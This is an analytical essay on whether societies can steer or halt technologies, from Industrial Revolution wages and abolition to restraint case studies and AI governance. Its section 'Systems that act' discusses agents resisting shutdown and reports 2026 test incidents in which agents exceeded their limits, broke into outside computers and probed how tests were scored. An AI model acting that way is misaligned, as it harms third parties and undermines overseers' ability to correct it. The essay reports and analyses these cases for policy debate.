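*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, is the fullest argument that people shaped the Industrial Revolution. It argues that society can steer technology, and that those with power usually steer it to suit themselves. Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, explains that the book rejects a view shared by optimists and Luddites, that society is like a car with an accelerator and a brake but a locked steering wheel.

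Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers don't necessarily benefit when machines make them more productive. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an owner replaces them with machines that make 200 yards with two attendants. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100. But a third attendant would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay the other two more. Workers can gain if cheaper cloth creates enough jobs elsewhere, or if new technology creates new tasks for people, but they also need enough bargaining power to claim a share.

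The main evidence comes from handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that their weekly wages fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' wages stayed at about 120. Average pay across both groups fell from 200 pence to 108, even though the industry's productivity was rising rapidly. Weavers had few ways to resist. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers went to prison for banding together to raise wages. Hansard records that the parliamentary committee of 1824 heard of employers who had been prosecuted for banding together to lower wages, but of none who had been punished.

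In their account, conditions improved from about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks, American methods made unskilled workers more productive, and workers gained votes and stronger unions. They argue that the early misery and the later improvement "were choices" and that neither was inevitable.

Machines were only part of the reason weavers' earnings fell. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' real earnings in 1820 were about a quarter of their peak around 1800, and less than half of their level in 1806. If so, weavers had already lost perhaps 40 per cent by 1806, when almost everyone still wove cotton by hand. As late as 1813, Britain had only 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. Overcrowding and the lack of a right to bargain explain the early fall in wages better than automation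 does. This supports the book's argument about power but weakens its argument about the direction of technology.

Historians also disagree about how badly other workers fared. The Cato Institute cites Emma Griffin, who argues that ordinary workers gained early on from steady jobs. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, repeats the book's claim that machines did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years. In a later paper, Acemoglu and Johnson are more cautious and accept that real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. The estimates they mention for real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent. Even the highest is only about half a per cent a year, so on any of these estimates workers waited a long time for much higher pay.

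The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that textile machines were to blame at all. In *Book review* he points out that Chinese wages soared while China made clothes with descendants of the same technology, and that incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. This is a serious objection to the claim that such machines inherently impoverish workers. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the gains depend on circumstances, though China's workers had no independent unions to bargain for them. Smith also complains that the book defines power as the ability to achieve one's aims, which is so broad that it would explain any outcome.

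Bargaining power may have mattered less than the book suggests. Paul Seabright, reviewing it in TLS (2024), notes that peasants' wages rose after the Black Death because labour had become scarce, even though elites were still in charge. British real wages also began rising steadily about thirty years before many working men got the vote in 1867. Votes and unions may have helped sustain the rise, but they came too late to start it. CEPR, by contrast, argues that the book doesn't take power seriously enough, because it overlooks how the winners rig the rules of the economy.

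Caprettini raises the most important objection on the question of steering. If societies choose among several technological paths, a historian should be able to point to the ones they rejected, but the book mostly describes the ones they took. The small jenny is one rejected path, though it is far from clear that cottage spinning could have clothed as many people as cheaply. Open Letters Review's *Power and Progress by Daron Acemoglu & Simon Johnson* adds that nothing indicates governments at the time could have directed technology towards workers. American manufacturers standardised parts because skilled workers were scarce, not to raise wages in Lancashire. The change after 1850 may therefore show that technology could have developed differently, but nobody intended it, so it fails the first test of steering.

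### Two different questions

| Attempt | Effect on the machines | Effect on who gained | Effect that lasts today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking textile machines, 1779 and 1811–16 | Local delays and moves | Higher pay for some knitters, briefly | None that is easy to identify |
| Export controls, 1690s–1843 | Slower spread abroad, probably | A small benefit to British manufacturers, and protection for Belgian machine-makers | Probably none |
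| Factory Acts, from 1833 | Safety guards from 1844 | Shorter hours for workers | Laws on hours and safety |

Garfinkel disagrees with Acemoglu and Johnson less than it seems, because they ask different questions. Garfinkel asks whether one person near the start of the Industrial Revolution could have done something foreseeably good for people more than two centuries later, while Acemoglu and Johnson ask whether a society, acting through laws, votes and unions, could have changed what its own workers got from the machines over a few decades. A British worker in 1850 could have been better off because of the Factory Acts even if no individual in 1780 could have planned them.

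Garfinkel suspects that institutions were nearly fixed, while Acemoglu and Johnson treat them as the main thing that people did change. The Factory Acts and the repeal of the combination laws support Acemoglu and Johnson on that point, but are much weaker evidence for their book's larger claim, that society can choose which machines engineers invent. That larger claim underlies present-day proposals to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

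### Abolition

The campaign against slavery, which had little to do with machines, is the best evidence that someone in the 1780s could do lasting good. In 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in British ships in 1807, and in 1833, the year of the Factory Act, it passed a law freeing about 800,000 people in the colonies, though most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Parliament gave the owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Other countries followed, including Brazil in 1888, and today no country's law permits people to own slaves, though forced labour continues illegally.

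The campaigners plainly intended this effect, and it has lasted. It is harder to tell whether it would have happened anyway. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher later replied that economic self-interest can't explain Parliament's ban on the slave trade, because the slave economy was still growing at the time. Slavery was also being challenged outside Britain. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and enslaved people in what became Haiti freed themselves by revolt. But France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, which suggests that abolition was not bound to last wherever it began. The London committee probably brought British abolition forward, though nobody can say whether by ten years or a hundred.

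Many campaigners hoped that ending the slave trade would force planters to treat enslaved people better until slavery died out, but it took a second campaign to end slavery itself. The campaigners also did not control what industry was doing. The American cotton crop, most of it grown by enslaved people, rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821 and became the main supply for Lancashire's mills.

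Abolition weakens the idea that people in 1780 had no leverage over the distant future, but it fits Garfinkel's narrower point that a technology's importance doesn't make working on it the best way to influence the future. The abolitionists worked to change a law and a moral belief, and they could know that ending slavery would be good without predicting anything about steam engines. Someone working on the steam engine to improve today's world would have had to predict a great deal.

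## How much can historical cases prove?

Garfinkel could make his point with a single example, the Englishman of 1780. Showing how often societies manage to halt or steer a technology would require a representative sample of everything people might have built, and some technologies are far better documented than others.

### Technologies nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how often societies hold technologies back, which he calls restraint. People remember the dangerous weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed to stop them, while weapons that were never developed past the design stage get a brief mention at most. People who come across such a weapon may assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it.

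Many of Maas's examples are obscure. Edward Teller, who helped to design the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would expect if states simply followed their interests.

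In an online comment, Maas described his list of about 160 candidate cases as preliminary and said that many of them needed much more analysis. The list includes grades for how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to advanced AI, which he called subjective. He was still discussing the cases in June 2023 on the podcast episode *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023), whose host called the slowdowns "apparently successful". The list is therefore useful for finding cases, but not for calculating a success rate.

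Missing records could mislead a historian. Suppose, for example, that people have proposed 200 technologies, built 100 and left 100 unbuilt, 40 of them because of risk. The true rate of restraint is then 20 per cent.

| What happened | Actual number | Share with surviving records | Number known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Unbuilt because of risk | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Unbuilt for other reasons | 60 | 20% | 12 |
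| Total | 200 | 55% | 110 |

A historian who relied on these records would find 8 cases of restraint among 110 technologies, or 7 per cent.

The result depends on assuming that technologies stopped over their risks are as easy to forget as other failures. They may well be easier to remember, because a public fight produces hearings, lawsuits and newspaper stories, while a project that runs out of money may leave no records. If records survived for 60 per cent of the technologies stopped over their risks and 10 per cent of the other failures, the historian would find 24 cases of restraint among 120 technologies, which is the true rate. Restraint is undercounted only if its records survive less often than those of proposed technologies in general. Maas is surely right that unbuilt technologies are hard to see, but he doesn't show that records of restraint survive less often.

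Some of the evidence is directly about AI. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 85 per cent of those cases, the system was already in use. Little can be inferred from that figure about when organisations usually give up, because the repository mostly covers systems in use. Chappidi and Singh note that evidence about systems that never materialise is less likely to be published. They also surveyed people who work on AI, partly to find projects that had ended earlier.

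### Was it really restraint?

Other biases make restraint look more common than it was. Some technologies on a list like Maas's were unpromising, and others were never held back. Maas counts the flying shuttle as delayed because it appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years, but apparently nobody had thought of it sooner. He also lists Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to relay radio signals. The United States put the needles up in 1963, then lost interest as communications satellites improved.

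Motives are also hard to establish, because historians have to reconstruct them afterwards. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine. The batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range, which seems a more likely main cause. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people may have thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they suited short trips.

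Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to determine, and that some governments gave up a technology because they thought it unworkable or too expensive. Chappidi and Singh find much the same in recent AI projects, which are often abandoned for reasons unrelated to ethics, with several reasons probably operating at once. They group the reasons into ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, technical problems, company politics, lack of resources and legal worries. It is even harder to establish why a government abandoned a secret weapon of the 1950s than why a company abandoned an AI system five years ago.

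It helps to use a stricter definition, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* does. The project looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms to others. The main doubt about its first three case studies, as with the covid vaccines, is whether anyone could have captured the gains, since a company that passes up a benefit it could not have collected has not resisted much. Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the lessons of the case studies, could not tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He adds that some of the gains, such as the savings from nuclear power, were easier to capture.

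The project's method also favours successes, because researchers brainstorm, ask around and then pick a promising example. By October 2023 they had investigated three cases, and AI Impacts listed eleven more that seemed plausible, including fracking and dietary restrictions.

### Harrison's study of protest

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) asked whether protest had helped restrain technologies comparable to AI. He was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had argued that general-purpose technologies spread by default and that saying no to AI is not an option. Harrison disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

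His framework compares what drives each technology's development and why people want to restrain it. The first comparison covers who builds the technology and its commercial, strategic and academic value. The second covers whether people fear a catastrophe and whether a "warning shot", such as the Fukushima meltdowns, has already shown the danger. He chose six subjects and estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of each outcome. He defined protest broadly, to include open letters and other public advocacy.

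| Subject | Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | End of Harvard's balloon experiment | 30–60 |
| Solar geoengineering | End of the British balloon experiment | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Disarmament in Kazakhstan | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | End of Sweden's programme | 1–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
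| Nuclear weapons | Later arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Changes to British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out | 10–30 |
| CFCs | National bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| CFCs | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Europe's halt to new approvals | 30–50 |

Harrison concluded that protesters can sometimes overcome powerful companies and strategic interests. He also thought that protest and expert advice to governments reinforce each other. In Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, protesters got 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989 cancelled. But American diplomats and experts, with money to help dismantle the weapons, were also important. Harrison's estimate of protest's influence is therefore low.

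Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case (his summary says two to five) and warned that he might have missed important factors. The exception is GM crops, which he studied at length in *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*. Even so, when a reader pointed out that the European Union imports many GM products, he replied that he had not known. European protesters had held back the approval and planting of GM crops, but they had not stopped all use of them.

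The sharpest published criticism concerns how Harrison measured the effect of protest. He originally took 100 per cent and subtracted the chance that the outcome would have happened without protest. In a comment on the study, Jobst Heitzig objected that an outcome was not certain just because it happened. If a ban has a 30 per cent chance of passing without protests and a 50 per cent chance with them, the protests add 20 percentage points, but the original formula gives 70. Heitzig concluded that the figures overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount. Harrison edited the study the next day and now defines the effect as the difference between the two probabilities. He did not say in his reply whether he had re-estimated the ranges, and another reader, Jamie Harris, still found the measure confusing.

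The new definition is the right one, but it doesn't make the estimates easier to check. Each event happened once, so nobody can observe either probability. The largest estimate also concerns climate policy, and Britain did not stop using fossil fuels.

Harrison's selection of cases is a bigger problem, because he looked for ones in which protest might have worked. Suppose societies halt 6 of 50 technologies that people protest against, and 18 of 150 that nobody protests against. The rate is 12 per cent in both groups, so there is no sign that protest helps, but a researcher could still write six case studies of halts that followed protests. Harrison's cases can't show how often protest works, but they do show that it sometimes precedes restraint, and in a few of them, such as the Harvard experiment, the timing makes its influence quite believable.

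### Which past cases resemble AI?

The choice of reference class can greatly change the answer. Vaynman and Volpe found that states reached an arms control agreement in 76 per cent of all episodes studied, but in only 20 per cent of those in the "dead zone", where the researchers expect AI to fall.

Harrison argues that general-purpose technologies are a poor reference class for restraining AI, even if AI is one of them. First, a technology that eventually spreads everywhere can still be held back for a long time, as the Ottoman Empire held back the printing press until 1727. Second, the forces behind earlier technologies were different. He thinks individual tinkerers developed electricity, the telephone and the car, whereas a few very rich companies are building the most advanced AI while the United States and China compete. People who want to pause AI mostly fear a future catastrophe, while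 the Luddites were defending their livelihoods.

His first point is sound. He is also right that a reference class for restraint should depend on what makes restraint easier or harder, but his second point doesn't hold for every general-purpose technology. Armed forces, for example, paid for much of the early development of computers. Who invented a technology may also matter less than how many people come to depend on it, and by that measure electricity may be a better guide to widely used AI than a cancelled balloon flight. A useful compromise is to compare attempts to halt AI research with other halts at the research stage, and attempts to restrict AI products with restrictions on other products already in wide use.

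Harrison's framework compares six subjects on roughly nine characteristics. With more characteristics than subjects, many explanations will fit the results equally well. Robin Hanson avoids this problem by comparing AI with big changes in general, but he must assume that AI resembles them in the ways that matter.

A single case can support opposite lessons. Hatz reports that researchers tend to treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning. But the years after 1945 were a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, and some researchers take the plan as evidence that radical proposals can be taken seriously. Maas is more hopeful than most about restraint, but thinks AI lacks several features that helped restraint succeed in the past, such as a long development period with no profitable uses.

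### What a better dataset would need

To build a better dataset, researchers would start with a fixed list of candidate technologies, chosen without regard to what happened next. They could, for example, trace every technology in a set of government research plans and expert forecasts from 1960. That list would include dull failures and uncontroversial successes, which collections of famous cases leave out. It would still miss secret projects and ideas that nobody wrote down.

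The researchers would also need to record whether anyone had tried to stop or redirect each technology. In the invented example, societies held back 40 of the 200 proposed technologies, or 20 per cent, because of risk. If people had tried to stop 80 of the 200 for that reason, including those 40, their success rate would be 50 per cent. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause needs to know the success rate of such attempts.

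The next step is to set coding rules that specify how long a stop has to last to count as a halt, and whether a ban on one component, such as the lead in petrol, counts as a halt, as steering or as both. For steering, the rules should require evidence that the change was intended, lasted and would not have happened anyway. Chappidi and Singh offer a partial model. They define abandonment, record the stage at which it happened, and exclude systems that an organisation merely updated or later brought back. Two people should code each case separately, because judgements about motive are uncertain.

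Regional and worldwide success need separate scores. According to Harrison, European countries grow about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, while the United States grows more than 70 million. Protesters therefore succeeded in Europe but failed worldwide, and a single score would leave out one of these results.

Worldwide halts will remain the hardest to judge, because people have attempted so few. If 20 independent attempts had all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

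## What could make AI harder to control than earlier technologies?

We could learn little about AI from even a perfect count of past halts if AI differs from earlier technologies in the ways that matter for control. People who think it differs in these ways point to how fast it is improving, how cheaply anyone can copy it, how hard companies and states compete over it, how much human work it may replace, and its growing ability to act without step-by-step instructions. Each of these would weaken a means of control that worked on an earlier technology, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

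### A century in a decade

Governments have usually been slow to steer a technology, and even the ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, the same delay would span 130 years of change at today's pace, and a government that responded at the usual speed would be writing rules for systems people had stopped using.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. People would then have to make decisions in rapid succession about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships and the moral status of digital minds, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse.

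The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends on how much thinking AI can do. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, says that the cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold every year. If AI now does a thousandth as much research as people do, at that rate it would do 2 per cent as much after one year, 40 per cent after two, and eight times as much after three, without having to improve itself. The paper expects very rapid progress even if compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly, but only once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

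The best objection is that research involves more than thinking. Suppose thinking takes half of a project's time, and building things and waiting for results take the rest. If AI made the thinking a hundred times faster, the project would be only about twice as fast. For the project to go ten times faster, the parts AI can't speed up would have to take less than a tenth of the original time. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related limit on AI itself in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of something like a self-driving car have to wait for it to fail in real conditions before they can learn from those failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

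The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months. This suggests that self-driving cars took two decades partly because current AI learns inefficiently from data, which could change. The point is fair for driving, but AI that learned more efficiently would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

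Research on AI itself has fewer of these delays, because most of the experiments run on computers. The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting that AI did a growing share of their research. These reports make the possibility of such a loop harder to dismiss, but they do not show that one has begun, because people still supervised the work and the companies did the measuring themselves.

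### Many users, light use

AI is spreading quickly by some measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached almost 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use at 62 per cent in May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, but notes that adoption of new technologies has been speeding up over time.

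Most people who use generative AI use it lightly. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90 per cent of them use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, so daily users would be about 15 per cent of everyone. One survey of use at work found a decline, while two others found continued growth towards 50 per cent. The lab describes adoption by firms as widespread and led by American firms, although a firm can adopt AI without changing much about how it operates.

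Narayanan makes the same point about an earlier survey in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity estimate assumes that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. The comparison with the personal computer is also skewed in AI's favour, because a computer cost far more than a chatbot.

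Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but those users take much longer to change what they do. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

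AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since an official could settle a major policy after one conversation with a chatbot. It also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, and neither shows how often the chatbot changed a decision.

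AI is easier to control while people use it lightly. An office that occasionally asks a chatbot to summarise a document could give it up far more easily than it could have given up typewriters, so AI was probably less entrenched in 2026 than one would expect from its number of users. That may soon change, because new abilities reach all those users at once. The internet spread more slowly because people first had to buy a computer and then a modem, which gave them years to get used to it.

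### No recall

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that determines how the model behaves. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can keep a copy and use it indefinitely, and a later ban or safety fix will not reach the copies people already have. Leaded petrol, by contrast, soon disappeared after refiners stopped making it, because drivers burned what was left. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex facilities, while a model spreads cheaply once somebody has released its weights.

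In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI systems are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. The main techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rival states to match new capabilities within months. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict the publication of model weights, and probably paid access to the best models. Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions would keep growing.

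Encryption software was just as easy to copy as AI models are. In the 1990s the American government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This precedent suggests that copying does defeat control, but that the consequences can be good. How far it applies to AI depends on what the copied model can do. Encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help whoever runs it to attack someone else.

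Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that find security flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and software companies now rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience, meaning that society prepares to withstand misuse instead of trying to prevent access. It eventually worked for computer security, after a period when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. It would work much less well for harm that nobody can repair. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on other obstacles, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

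The fact that models can be copied only partly supports the claim that AI is uncontrollable. A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and it doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further. Nobody can recall the capabilities of models already released, but a developer still decides whether to publish its next model's weights, and a government can regulate that decision.

### Profit at every step

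Matthijs Maas, who collected many of the cases of restraint described earlier, argues that governments found it easier to abandon a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way; when a single institution was in charge of it; or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI lacks these features or has them only weakly.

AI could be harder to stop than earlier technologies if it earns money while it is still being developed. Suppose a weapon costs 10 a year for ten years and is useless until it is finished. A committee that cancels it after four years saves 60 and gives up nothing that anyone is already using. Now suppose that each new AI model costs 10 and earns 15 within a year. Stopping at any point means giving up a profit of 5 and probably losing some customers to a competitor.

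A halt to AI development becomes much less likely to hold as the number of producers who must take part grows. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, gave up a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. It could do that alone because it paid for the work. Today several companies in at least two rival countries are building the most capable models, so any one that stops can expect the others to continue.

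Competition affects how companies use AI as well as how they build it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI will make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supplies. A firm that required people to check each decision would then fall behind firms that did not.

Carmakers and chemical companies competed with each other, as AI companies do, and governments still regulated them. A rule that binds every firm in a market puts none of them at a disadvantage, so companies can sometimes accept a law requiring something they would never do alone. Competition between states is harder to deal with, because no government can impose a rule on all of them. Even so, the superpowers agreed on some limits to nuclear weapons during a rivalry much more hostile than the one over AI. AI is more unusual in promising both profit and a decisive military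 advantage. Nuclear weapons earned no money, and the consumer products that governments have regulated gave no country such an advantage. AI's supporters therefore include both investors and generals, who often want different things from a technology.

Maas wrote in 2022, and the third feature may have changed most since then. Public opinion can turn against a technology within a few years, as it did with nuclear power, while the number of competitors and the potential profits are much harder to change.

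### If institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could lead to "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

One argument that AI could be harder to control starts from the observation that large institutions serve people reasonably well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. An economy needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers and officials, so institutions that neglect people too badly eventually stop functioning. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.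 People can buy coffee because others grow, ship and brew it for money, and buyers earn that money mainly through their own work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply than people can, there may be little other work for them to move to. Employers can also copy an AI system instead of training a new worker, and they do not have to pay it a minimum wage or social security contributions. People who expect to be replaced will also invest less in their skills, which makes them easier to replace.

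AI could become harder to control if it weakens citizens' bargaining power with the state. If a state collects 80 per cent of its revenue from wages and 20 per cent from company profits, a general strike threatens most of its income. If those shares are reversed because AI does most of the work, the same strike threatens only a fifth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. They also expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would help them grow richer.

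People could lose influence while becoming better off. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 10, workers' total income rises from 60 to 100, but production will increasingly serve whoever receives the other 90 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

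If AI reduced the need for workers, they could lose influence. This would reverse what happened in Britain after 1850, when workers gained influence while industry still needed large numbers of them. A slower pace would not fix this problem. Regulators can use extra time to learn about a dangerous product, but that time is less useful if the people who might demand regulation are losing influence meanwhile.

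The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the claim that people who lose economic importance will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the voters that politicians in many democracies court most. Norway has earned a lot from oil, which takes few people to produce, and has remained democratic. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that still depend on working people, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Both replies are reasonable, but the second suggests that strong institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them.

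Another objection is that accounts of this kind assume AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. This is a strong assumption, because people who lose their incomes tend to notice, and they would still be able to vote. Consumers without wages would also buy less from the companies that had replaced them.

So far there is little sign that AI is replacing workers on the scale the argument requires. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to Narayanan, forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan also agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that American unemployment is below 5 per cent and that employment and wages are rising even in jobs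 that looked vulnerable. Stanford HAI, however, reports signs that the effects are falling disproportionately on the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This evidence counts against any claim that mass replacement has begun, but it cannot refute a prediction about what would happen if AI became better than people at nearly everything.

### Systems that act

All the resistance to changing earlier technologies came from people, such as owners who had paid for them and companies that sold them. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, could itself resist. If someone is about to switch off an agent before it finishes a task, preventing the shutdown would help it finish. The same is true of almost any goal, so an agent could resist shutdown without anyone designing it to.

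Incident reports that developers and outside evaluators published in 2026 partly support the concern that AI could be harder to control. During tests, agents went beyond the limits their developers had intended and broke into outside organisations' computers. In one case, hundreds of agents took part, and evaluators concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. These incidents show that agents can take harmful steps nobody wanted and that containment measures can fail. Developers were able to stop the agents and tighten their controls, so the incidents do not show that agents can successfully resist correction. But developers have to notice an attack before they can stop it, and in the case involving hundreds of agents, the victim disclosed the attack before the developer had traced it to its own agents.

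Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first making sure it shares their goals, and that this does not "even seem particularly hard". They would limit a system's access and supervise its actions, much as a bank limits what one employee can do alone. The incidents of 2026 make the task look harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, though some of the incidents began with badly configured tests, an ordinary security mistake that engineers know how to fix.

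Whether agency makes AI different in kind therefore depends on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated outside a test. If agents remain worse than their overseers at spotting weaknesses, they will mostly be a new and troublesome product to regulate. But there is no example from earlier technologies of how to correct agents that become much better at it than their overseers.

### Hanson's reference class

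Robin Hanson doubts that differences like these justify treating AI as a special case. He points out that nearly every one of the many huge changes of the last few centuries was unprecedented by some measure. The people who warned against each new change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and they could always describe a scenario in which it led to huge losses. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad compared with earlier big changes.

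He disputes the claims that AI is an alien species, that separate systems will merge into a single agent, and that AI's effects can't be forecast. He would insure workers against losing their jobs and use legal liability to deter the worst outcomes. He accepts that AI may be more powerful than people, change things faster and affect more of society, but doesn't see why this should make it different in kind from other big changes. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, built from human writing, and thinks people should expect such descendants to disagree with them and win conflicts with them.

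Hanson is right that novelty proves little. Suppose there are 20 ways to measure a big change, and each change has an independent one in ten chance of setting a record on each measure. Then 88 per cent of big changes will be unprecedented in at least one way, so anyone looking for a reason to treat the latest one as special will usually find one.

But setting a record matters more if the technology also removes something that earlier control relied on. A new material wouldn't be harder to regulate just because it was the lightest ever made, but a technology that could replace most workers would weaken the strikes and labour shortages through which people have forced changes before. Hanson's argument is also more about whether AI will turn out badly than about whether anyone could control it. A reader who accepted his view of descendants might not mind if nobody could control AI, but that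 isn't evidence that control is possible. And the class of past changes can't include one that destroyed humanity, because nobody would have survived to record it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it and will take decades to unfold. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish four stages that people tend to conflate, and Narayanan gives an example of each and explains what slows it down.

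| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI editor for writing code | Models that can do a task are not always reliable at it |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
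| Adaptation by society | Software tailored to each person | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

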